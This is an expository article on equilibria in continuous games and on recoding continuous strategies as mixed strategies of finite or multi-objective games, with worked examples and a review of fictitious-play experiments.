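# Representing continuous strategies as finite mixtures in games and multi-agent reinforcement learning

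## What is a continuous game, and why do learning agents need to mix?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties, called players. Each player receives a payoff, a number that depends on everyone's choices. Firms that set prices are players, and so are programs that learn poker by playing one another. Most algorithms for solving games assume a finite game, in which each player picks from a finite list of options. But auction bids, the force a robot's motor exerts, bet sizes and the weights of a neural network all vary continuously. Several lines of research still apply finite methods to such choices by replacing the continuum with a few options and a probability for each. How much this replacement loses depends on the payoffs and on why a player would randomise at all.

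### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is one definite choice, either a single action in a one-shot game or a full plan of play in a sequential one. In rock-paper-scissors each player has three pure strategies, and a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Its support is the set of pure strategies on which it puts its probability. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, playing each move with probability 1/3 earns zero on average, whatever the opponent does.

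A player's best response is a strategy that earns them the most against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one if players may mix.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. A single function u then describes both payoffs, since player 1 receives u and tries to maximize it, while player 2 receives −u and tries to minimize u. Let U(p, q) be the expected value of u when player 1 uses the mixed strategy p and player 2 uses q. Player 1 can guarantee at least max_p min_q U(p, q) by choosing the p with the best worst case. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to at most min_q max_p U(p, q). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in every finite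 zero-sum game, and the number they share is called the value of the game. Equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee this value. A player who has found one can therefore secure the value without knowing anything about the opponent, which is a large part of why equilibrium strategies are an appealing target for learning.

Learning rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers measure how far off it is. Exploitability is the sum of what the players could gain by switching to best responses, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the current payoff cancels out of the sum, which leaves

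exploitability(p, q) = max_p′ U(p′, q) − min_q′ U(p, q′).

Suppose player 1 always plays rock against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Both players average zero, but exploitability is 1 because the opponent could gain 1 by switching to paper. Some papers, including *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), call exploitability NashConv. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. With two players, its exploitability is at most 2ε.

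### Why a learner has to randomise

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to its next action. A policy can be deterministic, with one action per situation, or a behaviour policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions at each decision point. An agent alone in an environment with fixed rules does not need to randomise, because the expected return from a random choice is an average of the expected returns from the individual actions and cannot exceed the best of them.

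Another adaptive agent changes this, because it can learn to predict. Agents in such settings are usually trained by self-play, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as modelling the opponent with the agent's own policy. Plain self-play with deterministic policies can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock learns to beat itself by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "self-play" more broadly, for training with a population of policies and a probability distribution over which of them to face.

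Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much being predictable hurts a player in a toy version of soccer. Two players move at the same time on a four-by-five grid. A player who carries the ball into the square the opponent occupies loses it, so a defender who knows the attacker's next move can block it indefinitely. Littman trained two policies with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. He trained two more with minimax-Q, which estimates the reward of each pair of actions, the agent's and the opponent's, and then solves a small linear program for the mixture of actions with the best worst case. After a million steps of training, he froze each policy and trained a new Q-learning challenger to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each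 policy won.

| Learning method | Opponent in training | Against random play | Against a hand-written policy | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-Q | random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| minimax-Q | another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy in the bottom row had the best record against both fixed opponents but won no games against a challenger trained to beat it. Littman attributed this largely to determinism, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The mixing policies won less than the 50% that an equilibrium strategy would guarantee, which Littman took as a sign that training had stopped too early. The challenger test is a rough measure of exploitability, which the win rates against fixed opponents did not show.

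### From lists to continua

Littman's players had five actions each. A continuous game has compact strategy sets, which in ordinary Euclidean space means closed and bounded, and continuous payoffs, so a small change in anyone's action changes the payoffs only slightly. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both endpoints, but not if it excludes them. The set of all whole numbers is not compact either.

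In a continuous game, a mixed strategy is a probability measure rather than a list with one probability per action. It assigns a probability to every interval of actions and to every set that can be built from intervals in countably many steps. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) classifies these measures by their support, which may be a single point (a pure strategy), finitely many weighted points, or an infinite set, as when a player draws a number uniformly from an interval. The expected payoff U(p, q) is in general a double integral, but it reduces to a weighted sum when both supports are finite.

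As in finite games, we can test whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium by checking only pure deviations, because a mixed deviation earns an average of what its pure strategies earn. Linear programming can solve finite zero-sum games, but continuous games are harder to solve because they require representing and optimising distributions over infinitely many actions (*DiffNash*, 2026).

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that every game with finitely many players, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. For two players, the proof maps each pair of mixed strategies (p, q) to the set of pairs (p′, q′) in which p′ is a best response to q and q′ is a best response to p. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, meaning a pair that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees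 that such maps have fixed points in finite dimensions, and Glicksberg extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces, such as the space of distributions over an interval. The result implies that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have a value, just as finite ones do.

The fixed-point argument relies on continuous payoffs when it takes limits of strategies. If a player chooses 0.79 for certain, then 0.799, then 0.7999, and so on, these strategies converge to choosing 0.8 for certain. With continuous payoffs, the expected payoffs also converge to the expected payoff from choosing 0.8, but they may not if payoffs jump at 0.8, and then the argument fails.

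### What goes wrong without continuity

Abraham Wald's 1945 game, in which the higher of two whole numbers wins, shows why the strategy sets must be compact. Whatever distribution the opponent uses, a large enough number beats it almost every time, so the game has no equilibrium. Discontinuous payoffs are a subtler problem, and more common in practice. In an auction, raising a bid from just below the highest rival bid to just above it wins the whole prize. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Solution Concepts* (2024) list auctions and contests among the important games with discontinuous payoffs. Later theorems, such as those of Dasgupta and Maskin (1986) and Reny (1999), show that some of these games still have equilibria.

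*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) gives a mild case. Two shops serve customers spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1, and each customer goes to the nearer shop. The first shop may locate anywhere from 0 to 0.8, the second anywhere from 0.8 to 1. If the second shop is at 0.8, the first can draw nearly 80% of the customers by locating just to its left, but only half by locating at exactly 0.8. The first shop therefore has no best location, so there is no exact equilibrium. Approximate equilibria exist for every ε > 0, and they would be enough for most purposes.

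The game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957 lacks even these. Two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 already has an extra half unit, which cannot move, on the second. Let x and y be the amounts that players 1 and 2 send to the first battlefield. Player 2 wins both fields exactly when y lies between x and x + ½. Up to a constant shift, the payoff to player 1 is

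- −1 if x < y < x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½,
- +1 otherwise.

Player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability. If y is strictly between 0 and ½, for example, the three choices give player 1 payoffs of −1, +1 and +1, which average 1/3. Player 2 can't lower that average by choosing any other y.

Player 1 cannot secure an average of more than 1/3. Suppose player 2 knows player 1's distribution. If that distribution puts at most 1/3 of its probability below ½, player 2 answers with y = 1. Player 1 then wins only when x is below ½ and otherwise gets zero or less, so the average is at most 1/3. If more than 1/3 of the probability lies below ½, player 2 picks a y just under ½, close enough that at least 1/3 of the probability still lies below y. Player 1 loses when x is below y and at best wins the rest of the time, so the average is at most 2/3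 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Player 2 can limit player 1's expected payoff to 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a similar argument shows that no distribution does better. Since 1/3 is less than 3/7, the game has no value. Every pair of strategies has exploitability of at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so no ε-equilibrium exists for any ε below 1/21.

This matters when solving a game by putting a grid on it. A finite grid always gives a finite game with an equilibrium, but here its value depends on where each player's grid points lie, even when the grids are very fine. Khan and colleagues found a value of 0.4 when both players use the same grid, however fine, and 1/3 when player 2's grid has a point closer to ½ from below than any of player 1's. If player 1 has the closer point instead, the same kind of calculation gives 3/7. Khan and colleagues resolve this by dropping the requirement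 that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them happens. "Just under ½" then becomes a valid strategy, and every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. A program cannot draw a number from such a distribution, but it can play the finite games that approximate it.

### When one choice is enough

Some continuous games have a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes. A payoff is concave in a player's own action if the payoff at the average of two actions is never below the average of their payoffs. A player with such a payoff loses nothing by replacing a mixture with its average action. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg, all in 1952, with the theorem that a pure equilibrium exists when the strategy sets are compact and convex, the payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave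 in their own action. Quasi-concavity is a weaker condition than concavity.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that concave games have an equilibrium, even when one player's choices restrict what the others can do. Rosen also showed that, under a stricter condition on all the players' payoffs together, the equilibrium is unique, and players converge to it from any starting point if they all keep adjusting their actions in the direction that improves their own payoffs. This is close to the best case for a learning system, since ordinary gradient methods suffice and the solution is one action per player.

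In a zero-sum game, the corresponding condition is that u is concave in x and convex in y (convex means that the graph bends upwards, like a bowl). *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization* (Parrilo, 2006) gives an example where the condition holds for only one player. The payoff is u(x, y) = (x − y)² on the interval from −1 to 1, and player 2 tries to guess player 1's number. The payoff is convex in y, so player 2 can settle on the single guess 0. It is also convex in x, where the condition requires concavity, and player 1, who maximises u, does best by choosing −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The value of the game is 1.

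### A worked example

Another of Parrilo's games is less symmetrical, and Adam and colleagues later reused it as a test case for their algorithm. Both players choose a number from −1 to 1, and player 1 receives

u(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y.

For fixed y, the payoff is a downward parabola in x, so player 1 does not need to mix. For fixed x, the curvature in y depends on the sign of x. When x is positive, the payoff is concave in y, so player 2, who minimises, may need to mix.

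The equilibrium has player 1 choosing x = 0.2, while player 2 mixes the two ends of the interval, with weight 0.78 on y = 1 and the remaining 0.22 on y = −1. To check it, begin with player 1's choice. At x = 0.2 the term 5xy equals y and cancels the −y at the end, which leaves

u(0.2, y) = −0.08 − 0.4y².

This is lowest at y = 1 and y = −1, where it equals −0.48. Player 2 is indifferent between these two endpoints and prefers them to any point in between, so it cannot gain by deviating.

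Next take player 2's mixture. The average of y is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, and the average of y² is 1, because both ends have square 1. Substituting these averages gives player 1's expected payoff from any x:

U(x, q) = 2.8x − 2x² − 2x − 0.56 = −0.48 − 2(x − 0.2)².

The maximum is −0.48, at x = 0.2. Neither player gains by deviating, and the value of the game is −0.48. The same calculation gives player 2's weights on the two ends. If the average of y is m, player 1's best reply is (5m − 2)/4, which equals 0.2 only when m = 0.56.

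Without mixing, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to about −0.094 at best. For y between 0 and 1, player 1's best reply is x = (5y − 2y²)/4, which earns (5y − 2y²)²/8 − y, and this payoff is smallest near y = 0.21. A negative y is worse for player 2 because player 1 can reply with x = 0 and earn −y, which is positive.

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1's best reply | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
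| y = −1 | x = −1 | 6 |
| y = 1 | x = 0.75 | 0.125 |
| y = 0.56 | x ≈ 0.54 | ≈ 0.03 |
| y = 0.21 | x ≈ 0.24 | ≈ −0.094 |
| y = 1 with probability 0.78, y = −1 with probability 0.22 | x = 0.2 | −0.48 |

Mixing therefore gains player 2 about 0.39, which is also the exploitability of the pair x = 0.2, y = 0.21. Played alone, 1 is a poor action and −1 is much worse. Playing the mixture's average, 0.56, doesn't achieve the same payoff either, because the payoff depends on both the average of y and the average of y². A single action fixes both, so playing 0.56 gives an average square of only about 0.31. Mixing −1 and 1 keeps the average square at 1 and lets player 2 set the average of y independently.

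### Three ways to make a strategy finite

Player 2 has infinitely many actions in this game but needs only two in equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium with finite support means finding a few actions of the original game, and weights on them, such that no player gains by deviating. For some classes of payoffs, theorems guarantee that a few actions suffice. Recoding a point instead takes one continuous action and writes it as a mixed strategy of some finite game. For example, x = 0.2 might become "1 with probability 0.6, −1 with probability 0.4", which has the same average. Whether this preserves the payoffs depends on their form, and in the game above it does not, because of the x² term. Mixing over a population combines whole policies, typically trained neural networks, using a meta-strategy that gives the probability of playing each one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the best-known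 family of such methods. The population contains only the policies that training has produced so far, so it may lack some that an equilibrium of the full game would need.

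## Can a continuous strategy be rewritten exactly as a mixed strategy of a finite game?

For some payoffs this takes one line of algebra. Suppose two players each choose a number from −1 to 1 and player 1 receives u(x, y) = xy, so player 1 wants the signs to agree and player 2 wants them to differ. Now write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. As x runs from −1 to 1, p runs from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability, and so can q. Substituting gives

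u = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q.

This is the expected payoff in matching pennies, a game in which both players show a coin and player 1 wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. The players show heads with probabilities p and q. Choosing x = 0.2 in the continuous game gives exactly the same expected payoff as showing heads with probability 0.6 in matching pennies, whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium of matching pennies, in which both players show heads half the time, corresponds to x = y = 0.

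Players of the continuous game can also randomise, for example by choosing 1 or −1 on a coin toss. That strategy has the same average as choosing 0, and with the payoff xy, the expected payoff depends only on each player's average. Many mixed strategies of the continuous game therefore correspond to a single mixed strategy of matching pennies, and merging them doesn't change the expected payoffs.

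### Why curvature breaks the simple recoding

In a finite game, an expected payoff is an average of table entries weighted by probabilities. If the opponent's strategy stays fixed, this average moves along a straight line as p goes from 0 to 1. In other words it is affine in p, meaning a constant plus a multiple of p. The substitution x = 2p − 1 keeps straight lines straight, so it can work only when u is affine in x for every fixed y and affine in y for every fixed x. On two intervals that means

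u(x, y) = a + bx + cy + dxy.

Every payoff of this form can be rewritten exactly as the expected payoff of a two-by-two game. The four entries of the game's table are the payoffs when both players choose an end of their interval. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) uses a related change of variables. It studies payoffs that are affine in each player's strategy, for any number of players, and shifts the equilibrium to the origin to simplify the proofs. The shift is harmless because the payoffs stay affine in each strategy. The game xy is matching pennies after such a shift and a change of scale.

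Recoding an action x in [−1, 1] as a mixture of the two endpoints fails when the payoff has a squared term. If u = −x², both endpoints pay −1, so every mixture of them pays −1, although choosing 0 would pay 0. A different substitution can handle some nonlinear payoffs. For example, x³y³ becomes the payoff of matching pennies if x³ = 2p − 1 and y³ = 2q − 1, where p and q are the probabilities that the two players choose 1. No such substitution works for −x², because it rises and then falls as x goes from −1 to 1, while the expected payoff of a mixture is linear in p.

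The number of actions the finite game needs grows quickly with the dimension of the strategy. If a strategy is a point in a square and payoffs are affine in that point, a player can mix the four corners instead. Several mixtures can represent the same point, but they all earn the same expected payoff. The centre, for instance, is an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners. A box with d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a ten-dimensional strategy needs 1,024 actions.

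### Utility before or after averaging

*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact recoding for curved payoffs too, using a multi-objective normal-form game. Each player in such a game has a finite list of actions, and each outcome gives the player a vector with one number per objective. A worker choosing how to commute, for example, might receive one number for speed and another for comfort. David Blackwell introduced games of this kind in the 1950s. To rank the vectors, a player needs a utility function, which turns each vector into a single number.

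With a mixed strategy, applying a utility function before or after averaging the payoffs can give different results. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, give the example of a commuter whose utility is speed times comfort. One day's trip scores (0, 2) and the next day's scores (2, 0). Calculating each trip's utility and then averaging gives 0. Averaging the trips first gives (1, 1), which has utility 1.

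In *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) argue that averaging should come first if a player cares about the average result of many plays ("scalarised expected returns"), and that the utility function should come first if the player cares about the result of a single play ("expected scalarised returns"). They prove that the two criteria are equivalent when the utility function is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the objectives. When it is nonlinear, the choice of criterion can change which equilibria a game has.

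The order of averaging and applying the utility function can also determine whether mixing is worthwhile. In an example from *AETDICE* (2026), a single decision-maker has two objectives, and the utility is the logarithm of their product. A half-and-half mixture of two actions has utility log 25 when averaging the objectives before applying the utility function, but log 9 when averaging the utilities of the two actions. A third action, played alone, has utility log 16 either way, so the mixture is the best choice only when averaging comes first. Otherwise, the third action is best.

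If the utility function is applied before averaging, a multi-objective game is an ordinary finite game with new payoffs in its table, and expected payoffs are still affine in the probabilities. Averaging first allows the payoff to be any continuous function of the probabilities, including a curved one.

### The construction

The recoding has three parts. The first turns each player's strategy set into a set of probability distributions. The distributions over k + 1 actions form a shape called the k-simplex, which is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A standard theorem in topology states that every compact convex set with k dimensions is homeomorphic to the k-simplex, meaning that there is a one-to-one matching between them that is continuous in both directions. A disc or a square can therefore be recoded as the mixed strategies over three actions.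 A ten-dimensional box needs eleven actions, although it has 1,024 corners.

The "identity game" is a payoff table that gives all players the same vector for each combination of actions. The vector has one entry for each action of each player, which is 1 if the player played that action and 0 otherwise. For example, with two players and actions A and B, the payoff vector is (1, 0, 0, 1) when player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. If player 1 plays A with probability 1/2 and player 2 plays A with probability 1/3, the expected payoff vector is (1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3). This vector lists every player's action probabilities, because the average of an entry that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1.

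The utility function does the rest. It takes this list, converts the probabilities back into the original continuous strategies, and applies the original payoff. In symbols, let f map joint strategies of the continuous game to joint mixed strategies, and let uᵢ be player i's original payoff. The new utility function is

wᵢ(δ) = uᵢ(f⁻¹(δ)),

where δ is the list of probabilities.

In the running example, the payoff is 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y on the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose player 1 chooses x = 0.2 and player 2 chooses y = 0.56. The corresponding mixed strategies are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.78, 0.22), and the identity game's expected payoff vector is (0.6, 0.4, 0.78, 0.22). The utility function recovers x = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and y = 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56, then applies the payoff formula to get about −0.205, the same as in the continuous game. The squared terms keep their correct values because the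 utility function squares x and y after the averaging.

For an interval, the homeomorphism is the simple rescaling used above. For an awkward shape, Röpke and colleagues suggest going through a ball. They choose a centre point inside the set and stretch or shrink each ray from it so that the boundary of the set lands on the surface of the ball. Mapping the simplex to the ball in the same way and joining the two maps gives the homeomorphism. This requires finding where each ray leaves the set. A short formula gives that point for a box, but in general a program may have to search for it numerically and repeat the search whenever it evaluates a payoff at a new strategy. Röpke and colleagues describe this method as probably inefficient and propose that a program might learn the map instead.

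### Which equilibria survive

Röpke and colleagues call a continuous game and a finite game "pure strategy equivalent" if their players can be paired off, a homeomorphism matches each player's pure strategies in the continuous game with mixed strategies in the finite one, and matched strategies always give equal utility. The construction proves that every continuous game with convex strategy sets in Euclidean space has a multi-objective equivalent. Conversely, a multi-objective game with continuous utility functions can be turned into a continuous game by treating each mixed strategy as a single point in a continuous strategy set. This direction is easier, and Röpke and colleagues had already used it in their 2021 paper.

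More than one finite game can be equivalent to the same continuous game. For example, in one continuous game, two players each choose a number from 0 to 3 and both receive the sum. The identity game is equivalent if the utility function multiplies the relevant probabilities by 3 and adds them. A table with payoffs (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 3) also works, with a utility function that only adds. Some equivalent games may be much easier to solve than others, and how to find the best one is an open question.

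A pure equilibrium of the continuous game always becomes a mixed equilibrium of the finite game, and vice versa, because if a player could gain by deviating in one game, the matching deviation would gain just as much in the other. As before, it is enough to check pure deviations in the continuous game.

Some continuous games have no pure equilibrium. In Parrilo's guessing game, with payoff (x − y)², player 1 must mix −1 and 1 in equilibrium. The recoded version is a finite game with no equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash's theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem assumes that expected payoffs are affine in each player's probabilities, as they are in ordinary finite games.

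The 2021 paper has an even smaller example, a variant of matching pennies. Each player's utility is p₁² + p₂², where p₁ and p₂ are that player's payoffs on the two objectives.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 2) |
| Player 1 plays B | (0, 1) and (2, 0) | (0, 2) and (0, 1) |

Each cell gives player 1's vector and then player 2's. If the utility function is applied before averaging, player 1 gets 4 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and player 2 gets the opposite. It is then an equilibrium for both players to mix half and half. If averaging comes first, both players always prefer a single action to any mixture. Against an opponent who always plays A, for example, player 1's half-and-half mixture has an average vector of (1, ½) and a utility of 1.25, while playing A gives 4. No pair of single actions is stable either,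 so there is no equilibrium.

That paper also gives a condition that rules this out. If every player's utility function is continuous and quasi-concave, an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. Quasi-concave means that a player likes an average of two options at least as much as the worse of the two. The proof turns the game into a continuous one and applies the theorem on pure equilibria of quasi-concave games from the previous section.

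### Mixing over mixtures

To cover the remaining equilibria, Röpke and colleagues introduce hierarchical strategies, which are probability distributions over mixed strategies. A player draws a mixed strategy and commits to it. To evaluate a hierarchical strategy, the player applies the utility function to the average result of each mixed strategy, then averages the resulting utilities over the draws.

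Choosing at random between two fixed actions can give a different utility from playing a mixed strategy. In one example, with the opponent's strategy held fixed, action A gives player 1 the payoff vector (3, 1), action B gives (1, 3), and the utility of a vector is the sum of its squared entries. Each action alone has utility 9 + 1 = 10, so if player 1 tosses a coin once and commits to "always A" or "always B", the expected utility is 10. If player 1 plays A or B with probability 1/2 each in every round, the average vector is (2, 2) and the utility is 8. Both methods choose A half the time on average, but committing to one action always produces an unequal vector, while mixing in every round produces an average close to (2, 2) over a long run.

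Röpke and colleagues suggest a practical interpretation of hierarchical strategies, in which a bidder might have to give an automated auctioneer one mixed strategy that stays in force for many rounds. But hierarchical strategies are mainly a tool for the proofs. Each mixed strategy of the continuous game corresponds to a hierarchical strategy of the finite game, with the homeomorphism transferring the probabilities, and equilibria also correspond. By Glicksberg's theorem, every continuous game has a mixed equilibrium, so every multi-objective game with continuous utility functions has a hierarchical equilibrium.

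The two levels are easy to confuse in the running example. Player 2's equilibrium strategy plays y = 1 with probability 0.78 and y = −1 with probability 0.22. These actions become "always play A" and "always play B" in the recoded game, so the strategy is hierarchical, a random draw between the two. But (0.78, 0.22) is also an ordinary mixed strategy of the recoded game, where it represents the single number y = 0.56. Reading the weights that way replaces player 2's mixture with its mean, which lets player 1 earn about 0.03 instead of −0.48.

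So the recoding is exact for both pure and mixed strategies, but only a pure strategy becomes a short, finite list of probabilities. A mixed strategy becomes a distribution over a simplex, which is as large an object as the distribution over an interval that it replaces.

### Learning in the recoded game

Röpke and colleagues tested the recoding with fictitious play, a classic learning method in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In their version, a player looks for the mixed strategy whose expected payoff vector has the highest utility, draws one action from it, and records that action. This needs only one counter per action, whereas fictitious play for continuous games must store a growing list of past strategies. However, the best response is harder to compute. In an ordinary finite game, a player can compare the actions one by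 one, but with a general utility function the best response may be a mixture, and finding it requires global optimisation.

Their first test was another of Parrilo's zero-sum games, with payoff 2xy² − x² − y on the interval from −1 to 1. Player 1's best reply to y is x = y², and player 2's best reply to x is y = 1/(4x) when that lies in the interval. Combining the two gives y³ = 1/4, so the equilibrium is x ≈ 0.397 and y ≈ 0.630. In the recoded game, these become the mixed strategies (0.70, 0.30) and (0.815, 0.185), approximately. Over 1,000 trials of 200 iterations each, the players came close to the equilibrium after about 100 iterations and kept getting closer.

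Averaging over past play matters in this game. If the players took turns answering each other's latest choice, a small error in y would double and change sign each round, and play would move away from the equilibrium.

The second test was a price competition between two firms from *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (Judd, Renner and Schmedders, 2012). Some customers want only firm x's product, some want only firm y's, and a third group buys from both but shifts towards the cheaper one. With the parameters Röpke and colleagues chose, the game has two equilibria. In each, one firm charges 2.168, sells to the mass market and earns 724.3, while the other charges 25.157 and earns 609.0, mainly from customers who want only its product.

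Prices in this game can be any positive number, and that set is not compact, so the theorem does not apply. Röpke and colleagues therefore restricted prices to a closed interval. With prices from 1 to 30, the learners settled on one of the two equilibria after about 150 iterations, and chance events early in a trial largely determined which. The lower limit excludes only prices at which a firm would lose money on every sale, since producing one unit costs 1.

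They then raised the minimum price to 4. In every trial, both firms converged to a price of 22.987 and a profit of 673.4 each. A short calculation from the demand formulas shows that this is an equilibrium of the truncated game but not of the original one. If one firm keeps its price at 22.987 and the other drops to 4, the lowest price allowed, the cheaper firm earns only about 637. Without the truncation, it could drop to about 2.17 and earn about 724, roughly 50 more than by staying at 22.987.

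This error is not visible in the learning curves. Convergence was faster and more uniform than in the game with the wider interval, and the final prices lie well inside the allowed range, so checking whether the solution sits on the boundary would not help. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that suitable intervals are hard to design and that users may need to confirm a solution in the original game. They also point out that the two firms together earn slightly more at the false equilibrium, 1,346.8 against 1,333.3, which might interest a market designer, but the false equilibrium does not solve the original game.

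### What the recoding gains

The construction itself gives little reason to share Röpke and colleagues' expectation that the tabular form of multi-objective games will make continuous games more efficient to solve. The identity game's table contains no information about the original payoffs. Any two continuous games with the same number of players and the same dimensions have the same table and differ only in their utility functions. To find a best response, a program has to maximise a nonlinear function over a simplex, where every point stands for a point of the original strategy set. This is the same search as before, with the extra work of converting back and forth.

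The experiments do not change this picture much, since both games have two players, one-dimensional strategies and known payoff formulas. In the price game, a firm that wants to charge 25.157 plays "30" with probability 0.833 and "1" otherwise, and its rival estimates the price from the frequencies. This means each firm responds to a noisy estimate of the other's average past price. Averaging the actual prices would avoid this noise, which has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 even after 200 observations of a steady price. One running average per firm would take no more memory than the two counters.

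Keeping only an average is also why the algorithm can learn only pure equilibria of the continuous game, a limitation that Röpke and colleagues state. In the running example, player 2's best reply is y = 1 if x is below 0.2 and y = −1 if x is above it, so player 2 keeps switching between the two and player 1's average has to stay near 0.2. But player 1 replies to the average of player 2's choices as if it were a single choice, and the best reply to a single y is x = 0.2 when y is about 0.17. If the averages settle, they must therefore settle at x = 0.2 and y ≈ 0.17, a pair with an exploitability of about 0.39. Treating player 2's past choices as a mixture of 1 and −1 doesn't fix this, because the weights are then about 0.59 and 0.41 instead of 0.78 and 0.22, and player 1 can hold the loss to about 0.01.

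The recoding is even less attractive for neural networks. Recoding a network with a million weights, each confined to an interval, would produce a game with a million and one actions per player, and finding a best response in that game would still require training a network.

The link is more useful in the other direction, for turning a multi-objective game into a continuous one. This requires no homeomorphism, since the mixed strategies already form a simplex. It allows gradient methods when the utility functions are smooth, and it led to the existence theorems for quasi-concave utilities and for hierarchical equilibria.

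Later research has mostly developed this multi-objective side, and nobody seems to have applied the recoding to the larger continuous games that Röpke and colleagues named as future work. *MOMAland* (2024), a set of benchmarks for learning agents with several objectives, notes that most earlier work assumed known utility functions and one-shot games. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, object to fixing the trade-off between objectives before learning begins, since a traffic controller, for example, may need to weigh throughput against fairness differently at rush hour. They define an equilibrium as a state where no player can improve one objective without giving up some of another, and they prove that ordinary solvers can find every such equilibrium by trying different weighted sums of the objectives. Because weighted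 sums are linear, it no longer matters whether they are applied before or after averaging. The recoding of a curved game can't use weighted sums, because its utility function has to reproduce the curvature.

Researchers have also applied nonlinear utilities to averages in games with many steps. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) studies a class of games, proposed by Gemp and colleagues in 2025, in which a player's utility is a concave function of how often the player visits each situation and takes each action there. With a concave utility, a player never does worse by replacing a random draw between two sets of frequencies with their average, so these players don't need hierarchical strategies. Player 2 in the running example does need them, because against x = 0.2 player 2 loses part of the gain by averaging the two ends in any proportion.

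## When does an equilibrium need only finitely many pure strategies?

In the running example, player 2 may choose any number from −1 to 1 but mixes only two of them in equilibrium. The expected payoff shows why so few are enough. The players choose independently, so for any mixed strategies p and q,

U(p, q) = 5 E[x] E[y] − 2 E[x²] − 2 E[x] E[y²] − E[y],

where E denotes an average over the player's own mixed strategy. Player 2's strategy may be an intricate distribution over the whole interval, but the payoff depends on it only through E[y] and E[y²]. Choosing uniformly from the interval, for example, gives an average of 0 and an average square of 1/3. A coin toss between −0.577 and 0.577 gives the same two averages, so it earns the same payoff against every opponent, and player 2 loses nothing by swapping the continuum for two points.

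### Separable games

A game is separable if each player's payoff is a finite sum of products of continuous functions, each depending on one player's choice. With two players, this means

u(x, y) = Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼₖ fⱼ(x) gₖ(y).

In a polynomial game, the functions fⱼ and gₖ are powers of x and y, and each player picks a number from a closed interval. Finite games are also separable. If fⱼ(x) is 1 when x is action j and 0 otherwise, and gₖ does the same for player 2, the coefficients aⱼₖ are the entries of the payoff table. Payoffs made of sines and cosines of the players' angles are separable too. The payoff e^(xy) is not separable, because its power series has a term in xᵏyᵏ for every k, and no finite sum of products can reproduce them all.

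The averages E[fⱼ(x)] are called the generalised moments of player 1's strategy. Two mixed strategies with the same generalised moments are called moment equivalent, and replacing one with the other does not change any player's payoff, whatever the other players do.

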